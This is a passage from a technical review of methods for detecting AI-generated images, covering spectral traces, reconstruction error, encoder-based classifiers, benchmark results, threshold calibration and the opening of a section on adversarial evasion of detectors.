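A row of two pixels shows the effect. The spectrum of [3, 1] is [4, 2], where 4 is the sum of the pixels and 2 is their difference. Inserting a zero after each pixel doubles the length of the row, giving [3, 0, 1, 0], and its spectrum is [4, 2, 4, 2], the original repeated. The third number measures how much neighbouring pixels alternate, which is the finest detail a row of four can hold. Its value of 4 is a copy of the first number, which measures overall brightness.

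The generator then applies a filter to fill the gaps. If the filter adds to each pixel the value on its left, the row becomes [3, 3, 1, 1]. The third number is now 3 − 3 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the copy is gone. But a generator learns its filters, and nothing guarantees that they are exact. If the filter adds only 0.8 of the value on the left, the row becomes [3, 2.4, 1, 0.8], and the third number is 0.8.

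In a full-size image, such remnants appear as regularly spaced peaks in the spectrum. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, attribute the peaks in GAN images to upsampling. Diffusion images have similar peaks, created when the decoder expands the compressed picture into pixels. Their spectra also differ from those of photographs at medium and high frequencies, especially along the diagonals.

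The pattern depends on the generator. In *Decoupling Semantics and Fingerprints*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found vertical stripes in the average spectrum of images from ProGAN, an early GAN, and isolated spots in the average spectrum of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A detector trained to recognize the stripes may miss the spots. Resizing and compression remove fine detail first, so a detector that relies on these peaks can also fail on pictures shared on social media.

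### Reconstruction error

Another approach is to ask how well a generator can reproduce the picture. DIRE, a detector for diffusion images, runs a picture through a diffusion model towards pure noise and back again, then measures how much it has changed. It uses a version of the diffusion process that adds no fresh randomness. At each step, the network estimates the noise ε̂ in the current image, subtracts it to get an estimate of the clean image x̂₀, and recombines the two at a new noise level τ:

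$$x_\tau = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_\tau}\;\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_\tau}\;\hat\varepsilon$$

Raising τ makes the image noisier, and lowering it makes the image cleaner. If the network's estimates were perfectly consistent, raising τ and then lowering it again would return the original picture. In practice this introduces errors, which tend to be smaller for images from a diffusion model because those are closer to what the network has learned to produce. A photograph contains detail that the model would not have generated, and lowering τ replaces some of it with detail that the model would generate. DIRE therefore treats a small change between the original and the result as a sign that the picture is generated.

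AEROBLADE, from 2024, uses no noise, only the autoencoder of a model such as Stable Diffusion. The autoencoder has an encoder that compresses a picture and a decoder that expands it again. Suppose a very crude decoder can only produce pixels in equal pairs. Its own output [3, 3, 1, 1] compresses to [3, 1] and comes back unchanged. A photograph with pixels [3, 2, 1, 1] compresses to [2.5, 1] and comes back as [2.5, 2.5, 1, 1], with an error of 0.5 in each of the first two pixels.

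In the same example, reconstruction also leaves a photograph with the values [3, 3, 1, 1] unchanged, so detectors may mistake plain, smooth photographs for generated images. A picture from a generator whose decoder has different limits may change as much as a photograph does, so the detector can miss it. Reconstruction works best when the detector uses the generator that made the image, or a closely related one.

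### Small classifiers on pretrained encoders

Many of the best current detectors start from a pretrained encoder such as CLIP or DINOv3. The developer leaves the encoder's weights alone and trains only a linear classifier on its features h:

$$p(\text{generated}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training chooses one weight in w for each feature, plus the constant b. For example, if two features have values of 2 and −1, their weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and the constant is −1, then the score in the exponent is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probability is 0.82. A real encoder may supply a thousand features or more, but training then learns only about that many numbers, compared with about 23 million for a ResNet-50.

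Limiting a detector to a linear classifier on an encoder's existing features is probably an advantage. A ResNet-50 can learn new filters for the exact traces of its training generator and ignore everything else. A linear classifier can only reweight what the encoder already represents, and there is no particular reason to expect an encoder trained on a vast range of pictures to represent the stripes left by one generator.

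The early evidence was mixed. Coccomini and colleagues also trained detectors on CLIP features, which scored 64.9% when trained on Stable Diffusion images and tested on GLIDE images, and 48.8% in the other direction, hardly better than their ResNet-50. But these detectors were not linear classifiers. They had 23 million weights besides CLIP's and were trained on only 12,000 images, so they could easily have overfit.

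Newer encoders are much better at telling generated images from photographs. Cozzolino and colleagues trained linear classifiers on encoder features, using ImageNet photographs and generated images from only Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested them on ten generators. The average ROC AUC was 0.849 with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and 0.988 with the largest DINOv3 encoder. The DINOv3 classifier separated PixelDiT images from photographs almost perfectly, although PixelDiT has no separate decoder to leave upsampling traces.

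Researchers disagree about why recent encoders are good at telling generated images from photographs. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Prevails*, argue that these encoders were already trained on generated images. They counted web addresses from two image-generation sites in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found a rapid rise from 2023. Encoders that learn from captions may also have been trained on pictures labelled as AI-generated. In their tests, DINOv3 and MetaCLIP 2 did much better than their predecessors, which fits this explanation. But the newer encoders differ in other ways too, and Zhou and colleagues did not isolate the effect of generated images by training an encoder with and without them.

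Exposure to generated images during pretraining can't fully explain how detectors recognise them. You et al. trained a linear classifier on features from MAE, an encoder that had learned only from ImageNet. It separated photographs from a leading diffusion model's images 91.7% of the time, though the classifier was trained on images from that same model. PixelDiT came out in November 2025, after DINOv3, so DINOv3 can't have memorised PixelDiT's images, but it could still have learned something general from older generated images.

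Cozzolino and colleagues looked instead for the physical cue. They moved a photograph part of the way towards noise with the same process that DIRE uses, then used the diffusion model to reconstruct it. The reconstruction showed the same scene as the photograph when the process went up to 60% of the way to pure noise. But the detector scored it as likely to be generated, even when the process had gone only a few per cent of the way. Since the content had not changed, the detector can't have been relying on malformed hands or impossible shadows.

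They then swapped frequency bands between photographs and their regenerated versions and found that the useful cues lay mainly at low to medium frequencies. This would explain why these detectors tolerate moderate compression and resizing. The result need not conflict with You and colleagues' finding that a ResNet-50 struggled when it received only the lowest frequencies, because that band was very narrow and the network did well on the next band up. Regenerated images also varied less in their features than the photographs did, much as Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that many generators cover only part of the range of real pictures.

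These detectors mostly ignore the traces that an autoencoder leaves in an image. When Cozzolino and colleagues passed photographs through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, the share that DINOv3 correctly accepted as real fell only from 97.9% to 95.5%. They count this as robustness, because the picture is still essentially a photograph. Zhou and colleagues list the same behaviour as a blind spot, along with missing edits to small parts of a picture. Ignoring autoencoder traces is probably useful to someone checking whether an event took place, but not to someone looking for any processing by a generator.

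The linear classifier's initial weights may also matter. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that Perception Encoder, which learns from images and captions, does worse than DINOv3 on images from the web under ordinary training, even though it separates photographs from generated images more clearly. The paper proposes setting the classifier's initial weights from the encoder's text features for descriptions of real and AI-generated images, so that training starts from what the encoder learned from captions.

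### Wrong cues in the training data

A detector learns whatever separates its two sets of training images, and the easiest difference to learn may have nothing to do with how the images were made. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* by training a detector on photographs of cats and generated images of dogs. Its performance fell sharply when they tested it on photographs of dogs and generated images of cats. A detector that had learned only to label cats as real and dogs as generated would score 100% on the first arrangement and 0% on the second.

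In GenImage, a widely used collection, the photographs are JPEG files and the generated images are not, so a detector can score well by recognising JPEG compression. That detector may then call a generated image real once someone saves it as a JPEG. Cao and colleagues reduced this problem in their tests by compressing all the generated images at JPEG quality 96. A detector can also rely on image size if every generated image is 512 by 512 pixels and the photographs vary in their dimensions.

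Developers can remove these shortcuts by pairing each photograph with a generated version of it. B-Free and DDA, two detectors from 2025, were trained on photographs from COCO and Stable Diffusion 2.1 reconstructions of them. Both images in a pair show the same scene, so a detector can't distinguish them by subject. If the developer also matches size and compression, most of the remaining difference comes from the generator.

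Cao and colleagues' results suggest that training on reconstructed images helps a great deal. They report balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on photographs and on generated images, so guessing gives 50%. A detector built on CLIP averaged 87.5% over five test collections after training on reconstructed images. UnivFD, an earlier detector that puts a linear classifier on CLIP, averaged 63.1% on the same collections after training on GenImage. The two may also differ in how much of the network was trained, so the data may not account for the whole gap.

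Training on paired data doesn't stop a detector from depending on one generator. A detector using DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, was trained on reconstructions by Stable Diffusion 2.1 and scored 99.6% on new images from that model, but only 49.3% on images from FLUX. *SSAFE* (2026) addresses this by choosing training images from generators whose images lie far apart in an encoder's feature space, and training only a linear classifier.

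### Designs from 2026

Wang, Chen and colleagues try to separate the general signs of generation from both the picture's content and the traces of particular generators. Their ODP-Net takes the features h from CLIP and assigns each one to exactly one of three groups:

$$h = h_{\text{general}} + h_{\text{generator}} + h_{\text{rest}}$$

If the features are [5, 2, 7, 1] and the first and last belong to the general group, then h_general is [5, 0, 0, 1]. The detector receives only h_general. A small network decides the grouping separately for each image. During training, the method combines one image's general features with the other two groups from a different image, and penalises the detector if its answer changes. Another step makes the general features of different generators more similar.

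The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent on generators not used in training. The last column covers pictures from social media and online communities.

| Version | GANs | Personalised diffusion | Text-to-image diffusion | Face swaps | Online pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ordinary training | 85.8 | 86.3 | 90.0 | 90.5 | 70.3 |
| With separation | 95.1 | 93.7 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 75.7 |
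| With separation and swapping | 93.6 | 90.9 | 99.1 | 99.6 | 78.7 |
| Full method | 94.3 | 94.8 | 98.9 | 99.4 | 77.2 |

Separation alone produces most of the accuracy gain. The other parts mainly reduce confident mistakes, and the cross-entropy loss on online pictures falls from 1.88 to 0.80.

The separation is far from complete. A simple nearest-neighbour test on the general features could still identify the generator 60% of the time. The leftover features, which should hold mostly content, distinguished generated images from photographs 99.9% of the time. The detector did become more accurate, but forcing it to use fewer features may explain the gain as well as a clean split between content and traces would.

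They also offer the physical justification that the traces of different generators occupy separate parts of the spectrum. If so, the difference between two generators' spectra should equal the sum of their separate differences from photographs. The correlation between that difference and that sum averaged 0.87 over eight pairs of generators. But a high correlation is also likely when one generator's traces are much stronger than the other's, whether or not the traces overlap. The correlation was 0.97 for a pair of GANs, whose traces one would expect to overlap a good deal.

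Zhang, Zhu and colleagues address a different problem, that a summary of the whole picture can drown out small local faults. Their detector, MDMF, divides the picture into 49 patches, takes DINOv2's features for each, and uses a small network to reduce these to a short "signature" that should contain less about the subject. It then compares the signatures with those of a set of reference photographs. The similarity k of two images is 1 if all their signatures match and approaches 0 as they move apart. The score of a new image y is

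$$S(y) = \overline{k(x, x')} + k(y, y) - 2\,\overline{k(x, y)}$$

where x and x′ are reference photographs and the bars mark averages. If the references have an average similarity of 0.8 to each other and the new image has the same similarity to them, the score is 0.8 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.2. If its similarity to them is only 0.3, the score is 1.2, and the detector is more likely to call it generated. This formula comes from a statistical test for whether two sets of samples have the same source. With a single new image, the first two terms never change, so the score simply ranks images by how little they resemble the references.

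In the ablation, using patches improved detection more than using the statistical test. On ImageNet images, an ordinary classifier using whole-picture features had a ROC AUC of 0.901, and adding the test lowered it to 0.865. Patch signatures reached 0.932 with an ordinary classifier and 0.957 with the test. Letting each patch vote separately gave at most 0.944, and much less if the threshold for a patch's vote was badly chosen.

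Cao and colleagues' PROBE goes looking for a detector's blind spots. It adds a small set of trainable weights to Stable Diffusion and adjusts them to lower the loss

$$L = -\log(1 - p(\text{generated})) + \lambda\, L_{\text{perceptual}}$$

The first term rewards images that the detector mistakes for photographs. The second keeps each image similar to what the unaltered generator would have made from the same noise and prompt, because the search could otherwise produce nonsense that fools the detector. The detector then trains on these images along with ordinary generated images and photographs. Dunn and colleagues earlier retrained a GAN against a classifier in a similar way, but PROBE is meant to improve detection of images from other generators.

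With a ResNet-50, balanced accuracy over five test collections rose from 62.9% to 76.0%. Adding ordinary Stable Diffusion images raised it only to 67.5%, and small adversarial perturbations of such images to 70.6%, so the search helps beyond simply adding data. Most of the gain came from the first round, with the second and third adding 1.3 and 0.7 points. The gain also varied by generator. The ResNet-50 still did no better than guessing on images from BigGAN and Adobe's Firefly, and the DINOv2 version improved only from 49.3% to 66.8% on FLUX images.

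Ensembles combine several large encoders in the hope that they make different mistakes. *HEDGE* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses three DINOv3 detectors trained on increasingly varied or damaged images, a fourth that receives images at higher resolution, and a fifth built on MetaCLIP 2. It averages their scores before converting them to probabilities. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 are almost equal, but the corresponding scores are 4.6 and 9.2, and averaging the scores preserves that difference. Two extra rules apply when the high-resolution detector disagrees with all the others, or when it and the MetaCLIP 2 detector strongly agree against the other three.

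Combining the five detectors improves detection only slightly. On distorted images, the best of the first three detectors had a ROC AUC of 0.897 by itself, and all five together reached 0.909. The extra rules barely changed this. On clean images, the ROC AUC rose from 0.987 to 0.990. Two of the detectors also process a mirrored copy of each image, so each image requires seven runs of a very large encoder.

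Most of a detector's performance therefore seems to come from the encoder and the training images. Researchers still disagree about whether to retrain the encoder. Zhou and colleagues say that fine-tuning damages its general features, while Cozzolino and colleagues got their best result, a ROC AUC of 0.995, by lightly fine-tuning DINOv3. HEDGE retrains its DINOv3 encoders completely, but on far more varied images than either of the other groups used, which may prevent the damage that Zhou and colleagues describe.

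### Detectors that explain their verdicts

Several recent detectors use a vision-language model to write out the reasons for a verdict, which a moderator or a court may want as well as a score. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GenShield*, trained such a model on 66,000 images with written answers that give a verdict, describe the picture and explain the verdict. For a generated pizza, the model might point to the texture of the cheese or the direction of the shadows. It also learns to repair visible faults in generated images by describing what is wrong, redrawing the picture and repeating until it finds nothing more to fix.

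Learning to repair appears to help with detection. The model averaged 96.4% accuracy across ten generators when trained on detection alone and 98.8% with the full method. But giving reasons doesn't guarantee that a detector is accurate. After training on the same data, AIDE, which has no language model, scored 97.0%, ahead of two detectors that explain their answers, AIGI-Holmes (95.6%) and FakeVLM (81.2%). Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, was 99.8% accurate on images from one generator but 63.0% accurate on images from a larger version of it.

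None of these figures measure whether the reasons are true. GenShield's answer format also puts the verdict first, and if the model writes in that order, the reasons can't have led to the verdict. Wu, Lu and colleagues argue that language models tend to rely on visible oddities and sometimes invent them. Cozzolino and colleagues' detector recognised regenerated photographs in which the scene was intact, using statistical differences that people can't see. For such an image, an explanation about shadows or texture would be wrong even if the verdict was right. A written reason is most useful when it names a visible fault, such as a sixth finger, and a person then checks for it.

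## How detectors perform on new generators and processed images

A detector that scores well on its own test images can fail in use if an image comes from a generator whose traces differ from those in the training set, or if someone has compressed, resized or photographed the image, which can erase the traces. Scores depend heavily on which of these problems a test includes. In a 2026 competition, the best entry reached a ROC AUC of 0.97 on distorted images. In another 2026 test, ten detectors caught an average of 28% of fabricated pictures that had circulated with news stories.

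### Generators missing from the training set

*CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2020) introduced a detector, now usually called CNNDetection, that was trained on images from one GAN, ProGAN, and also recognised images from other GANs. The caution in the title was justified. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025), Li, Yan and colleagues retrained CNNDetection and ten other detectors on 144,000 images from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tested the detectors on AIGIBench, which has 25 sets of images from GANs, text-to-image models, face-swapping programs, portrait generators, social media and AI art sites.

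CNNDetection caught 95% of the ProGAN images, but only 4% to 16% of those from seven newly introduced diffusion models, such as FLUX.1 and DALL-E 3. It also caught fewer than 10% of the images from five other GANs. Its training images showed only cars, cats, chairs and horses, which may have made these results worse.

The best of the 11 detectors, SAFE, correctly classified 79.9% of all images. The median detector's accuracy was 67.9%, and guessing gives 50%. SAFE caught 99.8% of the images from FLUX.1 but only 1.8% of those from DALL-E 3, an older generator, and 1.1% of those from the face-swapping program SimSwap. It caught 8.5% of the pictures from AI art sites.

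A generator's age is therefore a poor guide to how hard its images are to detect. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), too, the detector was weakest on the generators with the fewest training images, not on the newest ones. Leaving a whole family of related generators out of training lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, a ranking score similar to ROC AUC, by two to eight points. An earlier version of the test had given scores above 0.99 for six of ten generators, but differences in file format and closely related generators in the training set had probably inflated them. The loss of two to eight points is modest compared with those in AIGIBench. Training on ten generators instead of two may explain much of the difference.

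### Traces lost in processing

The earlier example of upsampling ended with the pixels [3, 2.4, 1, 0.8], whose alternating sum of 0.8 was the generator's trace. A slight blur that replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its left-hand neighbour, using the last pixel as the first one's neighbour, turns the row into [1.9, 2.7, 1.7, 0.9]. The total brightness is still 7.2, but the alternating sum is now 1.9 − 2.7 + 1.7 − 0.9 = 0, so the trace is gone. JPEG compression can also remove the trace by rounding. It stores each level of detail as a whole number of steps, usually with larger steps for finer detail. If the step for the finest detail is 2, a trace of 0.8 rounds to 0.

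In AIGIBench, JPEG compression at quality 50 cut the share of generated images that SAFE caught from 63% to 0%. After compression, eight of the 11 detectors labelled almost every image as real, catching fewer than 2% of the generated ones. UnivFD, the simple classifier on CLIP features, held up best, catching 33%.

In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues measured how ordinary sharing affects detectors. Their 2025 dataset, RRDataset, contains 10,000 photographs and 10,000 generated images, 60% of them on subjects such as war, disasters and public health. They sent every image through messaging and social media apps two to six times. Separately, they "re-digitised" every image by scanning a print, or by photographing a print, a screen or a projection.

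They tested 17 detectors and ten vision-language models, after fine-tuning 16 of the detectors on part of the dataset. Unfamiliar generators should therefore matter less here than in AIGIBench. The best detector, DRCT, was right 89.6% of the time overall, and the median was 67.0%. GPT-4o, the best vision-language model, reached 84.1% with no training for the task. The table gives the accuracy of some of these systems and of people who took the same kind of test.

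| | Generated: original | Generated: shared | Generated: re-digitised | Photographs: original | Photographs: shared | Photographs: re-digitised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT | 93.5 | 92.8 | 64.3 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 96.2 |
| DIRE | 89.7 | 90.3 | 1.4 | 98.3 | 97.9 | 98.9 |
| AIDE | 79.0 | 74.7 | 76.0 | 78.9 | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| SAFE | 98.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 88.2 | 98.9 | 98.8 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 79.4 | 69.2 | 92.7 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
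| People, everyday subjects | 64.9 | 46.9 | 42.0 | 81.7 | 71.6 | 83.5 |
| The same, after examples | 66.4 | 66.3 | 63.2 | 85.3 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| People, news subjects | 46.2 | 23.3 | 29.2 | 84.2 | 79.1 | 65.2 |
| The same, after examples | 58.6 | 42.2 | 38.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 86.8 |

SAFE detected almost all the original generated images but almost none of the shared copies. DIRE, which measures how well a diffusion model can reconstruct a picture, still worked on shared copies but missed nearly all the generated images that had been photographed or scanned. A photograph of a screen contains camera noise and the screen's texture, which the diffusion model presumably reconstructs as badly as the details of any other photograph. AIDE lost little accuracy in either case, but it misclassified a fifth of the originals.

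*GlobalForge* (2026) traces these failures to detectors' reliance on patterns among neighbouring pixels. After training on crops, which preserve those patterns, UnivFD lost about 8.8 points of balanced accuracy when tested on resized images, even though resizing keeps the whole scene. The proposed detector smooths the encoder's features and makes each image patch draw on distant patches instead of nearby ones.

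This helps, but not against everything. Blur lowered the balanced accuracy of one version from 89.3% to 70.0%, and of another from 87.8% to 84.7%. JPEG compression changed none of the 14 detectors' scores in that test by more than 1.5 points, whereas the changes in AIGIBench were much larger. Several of the 14 were already near 50%, and the compression may have been milder than in AIGIBench.

### How well people do

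For the human part of RRDataset, Li, Wang and colleagues had 192 people judge images on a 4K screen with no time limit. The group shown everyday subjects was right 65% of the time, and the group shown news subjects was right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Most errors were generated images judged to be real. After the images had been shared, the news group recognised only 23% of the generated ones.

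After a short session with example images, accuracy rose to 73% and 65%. The gains were largest on shared and re-digitised images, perhaps because people learned to ignore the marks of compression and re-photographing. No comparison group repeated the test without seeing examples, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

70% of the everyday group and 89% of the news group said they choose "AI-generated" when unsure. Li, Wang and colleagues interpret this as a crisis of trust. But the news group's answers in the first test did not match what they said about their habits. They labeled only about 31% of the original images as AI-generated, when half of them were.

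### The NTIRE 2026 challenge

*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that combined new generators with heavy image processing. The organisers collected 108,750 photographs and 185,750 images from 42 text-to-image generators released between 2022 and 2026. They wrote the prompts from captions of real photographs and matched the real and generated images in size, shape and JPEG quality, which removes some of the easiest shortcuts for detectors.

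The organisers supplied a training set covering 20 generators and 12 kinds of transformation. They held back most of the newest generators, and none of the ten in the final hidden test, including Nano Banana 2, GPT Image 1.5 and Grok Imagine, was in the training set. Half of the test images went through one to five transformations in sequence. The organisers used 36 kinds of transformation across all stages, including blur, cropping, repeated JPEG compression, compression by neural networks, invisible watermarks and attacks that erase watermarks.

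Of 511 registered participants, 20 teams submitted valid final entries. The table gives the ROC AUC of five teams, averaged over two test sets of 2,500 images each.

| Team | Encoders | Undistorted images | Distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICV | six DINOv3 encoders | 0.9974 | 0.9723 |
| Ant International | two of the largest DINOv3 encoders | 0.9972 | 0.9721 |
| TeleAI-TeleGuard | EVA-CLIP | 0.9786 | 0.9251 |
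| vincentlc | SigLIP 2 | 0.9527 | 0.8730 |
| Shallow Real | one DINOv3-Large | 0.9953 | 0.8336 |

Shallow Real nearly matched the winner on undistorted images, so it had little difficulty with the new generators, but it was weaker on processed images. The team trained on the official images and one other collection, using the organisers' standard distortions. MICV trained on millions of images, starting with single distortions and progressing to long chains of them. Ant International distorted its images at four levels of severity, with six distortions per image at the highest level.

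Severe distortion in training was probably necessary, but it does not explain the whole gap. The vincentlc team applied up to three distortions to every training image and still scored only 0.8730. The two leaders also used larger models or more models, and Ant International found that bigger encoders and higher resolution consistently helped. No team varied these factors one at a time against the winning system, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

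The held-back generators were also less new to the two leading teams than the test design suggests. MICV had added its own training images from Seedream, GPT-Image and Nano Banana Pro, and both teams had used Z-Image. The hidden test included generators from all four families. Scores near 1 on undistorted images therefore show how well a detector can do when it has recent examples from related generators, and are weaker evidence of how it would do on an entirely new family.

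In *REALIS*, the same group (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) built a harder test from similar material. They selected photographs and generated images that closely resembled each other in content and quality, without using any detector's output to choose them. They trained existing detectors on 1.1 million images, but left neural compression, repeated compression, watermarks and attacks out of the training distortions. The best ROC AUC was 0.985 on the ordinary test and 0.752 on the hardest processed images. The best detector used as released scored 0.550 on those hardest images.

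In that harder set, detection performance depended more on the generator than on the subject of the picture. ROC AUC, averaged over 16 systems, varied by about 0.31 between generators and by 0.05 between kinds of content. Images from Kandinsky 5 were consistently hard to detect, while those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo were fairly easy. Repeated compression reduced detection performance even at its mildest setting.

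### Pictures in circulation

Researchers can control the generators and distortions in a competition, but not in pictures they collect from the public. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,975 images that users of social media and the checking service TrueMedia.org had flagged as suspicious in 2024. They kept only images with realistic faces. Seven people labelled the images by tracing their sources and looking for visible faults, and discarded any they could not classify.

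Three open-source detectors had ROC AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on their original test data but 0.52 to 0.56 on this collection. The best of eight commercial models had an ROC AUC of 0.90 and an accuracy of 82%. Fine-tuning on 60% of the collection raised the ROC AUC of one open-source detector, NPR, from 0.53 to 0.73 but barely helped the other two.

Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained analysts are at least 90% accurate. When the team's leader rechecked 269 image labels, 9% changed, all of them to or from "unknown". Colleagues who use the same methods can agree and still be wrong, but these analysts could search for an image's origin, which RRDataset's participants could not.

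For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched news outlets, fact-checking sites and social media for images that had circulated with claims about public events, and for some openly disclosed AI images such as fashion advertising. They accepted 600 as generated or edited with AI, each on specific evidence such as the creator's admission or the original photograph. One edit removed two parked vehicles from a picture that someone had submitted as proof that they had cleared a fire hazard. For comparison, the researchers added 638 genuine photographs of related subjects.

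The table shows the average results in per cent for 24 systems, using images cropped to remove any surrounding post.

| Kind of system | Number | AI images caught | Photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image detectors | 10 | 27.6 | 11.6 | 58.0 | 66.6 (B-Free) |
| Multimodal models trained for detection | 6 | 38.7 | 17.8 | 60.4 | 67.7 (UniGenDet) |
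| General multimodal models | 8 | 51.9 | 5.6 | 73.1 | 79.2 (Gemini-3.8-Flash) |

Knowledge of the news probably explains part of the general models' lead. Kimi-K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because it had information that the sign survived the wildfire. The models' training data may also have included some of the fakes or articles debunking them. The models also use what surrounds a picture. On the 126 images that came with a post or caption, cropping out the surroundings lowered the general models' average detection rate by 12.8 points. For the 12 images whose surroundings contained both a sign of AI use and text about the claim, the rate fell by 44.8 points.

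Small edits were especially hard to detect. Yu and colleagues had the original photographs for 20 of the edited images, and for 17 of these pairs, most systems accepted both versions as real. None of the 24 systems could distinguish the image with the vehicles removed from its original.

### Why competition scores are higher

People flag or investigate pictures that are hard to judge, so collections like these contain more difficult cases than a random sample of generated images. They also include edited photos in which most of the pixels still come from a camera, whereas NTIRE's generated images came from text prompts. A picture's processing history is usually unknown, so developers often can't match the training distortions to it.

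The detectors also differ: most of the open-source ones in the field tests were trained on a narrow range of older generators, while the NTIRE leaders trained very large models for that competition. But weak detectors can't explain the whole gap. Yu and colleagues' own PE-518 averaged a ROC AUC of 0.986 on eight other collections, four of them gathered largely from the internet, but scored 0.566 on WildAIGC-Bench. Two members of the winning NTIRE team helped write *WildAIGC-Bench*, but their winning system was not among the 24, so its score on those images remains unknown.

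### From scores to alarms

As the earlier website example showed, most of a good detector's alarms can be false when generated images are rare. If 1% of images are generated, a detector that catches 95% of them with a false positive rate of 5% flags 95 generated images and 495 photographs in every 10,000 images, so only about 16% of its alarms are right. In general, if π is the share of images that are generated, R the share of those that the detector catches and F the false positive rate, then

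$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

The table applies this formula to the example and to three systems from the field tests.

| System | Caught | False positive rate | Alarms right if 50% are generated | Alarms right if 1% are generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95% | 5% | 95% | 16% |
| Best commercial model, Deepfake-Eval-2024 | 71% | about 1.2% | 98% | 37% |
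| Gemini-3.8-Flash, WildAIGC-Bench | 60% | 1.6% | 97% | 28% |
| B-Free, WildAIGC-Bench | 36% | 3.1% | 92% | 10% |

The commercial model's false positive rate is calculated from its reported precision (the share of its alarms that were correct), which was 99% on a collection where about 63% of the images were fake. Because the 99% is rounded, the last figure in the model's row could be anywhere from 28% to 54%. Ordinary photographs may also cause fewer false alarms than the suspicious or newsworthy ones in these tests.

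An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the detector then misses more generated images. NTIRE published only ROC AUC, which does not show how many more. If the scores of photographs and generated images follow two bell curves of equal width, the winner's AUC of 0.9723 on distorted images would roughly correspond to catching 86% of generated images at a false positive rate of 5%, 65% at 1% and 35% at 0.1%. If 1% of images were generated, 78% of the alarms at the 0.1% rate would be correct, but the detector would miss about two-thirds of the generated images.

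The right threshold also changes with the generator. Suppose a detector gives photographs scores of up to 0.3 and last year's generated images at least 0.7, so the operator sets the threshold at 0.5. If a new generator's images score between 0.35 and 0.45, the detector still ranks them all above every photograph, giving an ROC AUC of 1, but it misses them all because they score below the threshold.

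Less extreme versions occur in practice, as GenSyn10 showed with a fourth generator. In *REALIS*, the detector DMID had a ROC AUC of about 0.92 on images from one FLUX model but caught only 35% of them at the default threshold of 0.5. Processing can also shift scores. When Li, Yan and colleagues compressed their test images, the share of generated images that UnivFD caught fell from 71.5% to 33.0%. Its average precision, which like ROC AUC measures ranking, fell only from 75.6% to 71.6%, so most of the loss came from the threshold.

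To expose this problem, *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) sets the threshold on images from known generators and keeps it for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which the detectors were not trained on. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) proposes shifting the threshold by a single number, without retraining the detector.

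A single threshold is not enough when different images need different thresholds. In *REALIS*, processing generally made conventional detectors miss more generated images and flag more photographs. Lowering the threshold would recover some of the missed images but add still more false alarms. No threshold can separate the two groups if a detector no longer tends to score generated images higher than photographs. After JPEG compression, SAFE's average precision in AIGIBench was 48.7%, about what random scores would give.

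## How detectors withstand deliberate evasion

A detector classifies images as "generated" or "photograph", so an attacker can make adversarial examples against it. Ordinary compression and resizing also weaken the evidence a detector uses, but an attacker deliberately looks for the small change that alters its score the most. Such attacks can cause a detector that is almost always right on ordinary images to misclassify almost every attacked image. Defences recover part of the lost accuracy, but several reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

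### Errors in both directions

The upsampling example shows how little an attacker may need to change. The generated pixels [3, 2.4, 1, 0.8] have an alternating sum of 0.8, which is the generator's trace. Changing each value by 0.2 to get [2.8, 2.6, 0.8, 1] removes the trace. A photograph with the pixels [3, 3, 1, 1] has no trace, but changes of the same size turn it into [3.2, 2.8, 1.2, 0.8], which has one. An attacker can therefore pass off a generated image as a photograph or make a photograph look generated. For example, a politician embarrassed by a genuine photograph could circulate an altered copy and cite the detector's result as evidence that the image was generated.

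In early tests, it was easier to make generated images pass as photographs than to make photographs look generated. Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, changed pixel values by the smallest possible amount. Changing 1% of the pixels made half of the generated images pass as photographs, but making half of the photographs look generated required changing almost 7%. *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) reports a similar imbalance for a ResNet-50 detector, whose accuracy fell from 99.8% to 44.7% under a simple white-box attack. The detector still identified 83% of the photographs correctly but, judging from the published figures, only about 7% of the generated images.

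### Losses by attacker knowledge

Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, attacked two detectors built on CLIP and two built on convolutional networks. They used 1,500 images, half photographs and half AI-generated, and changed pixel values in both kinds by at most 8/255. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, attacked seven detectors and then tested the attacked images on other detectors. The table gives their results for changes of up to 16/255, which can be visible.

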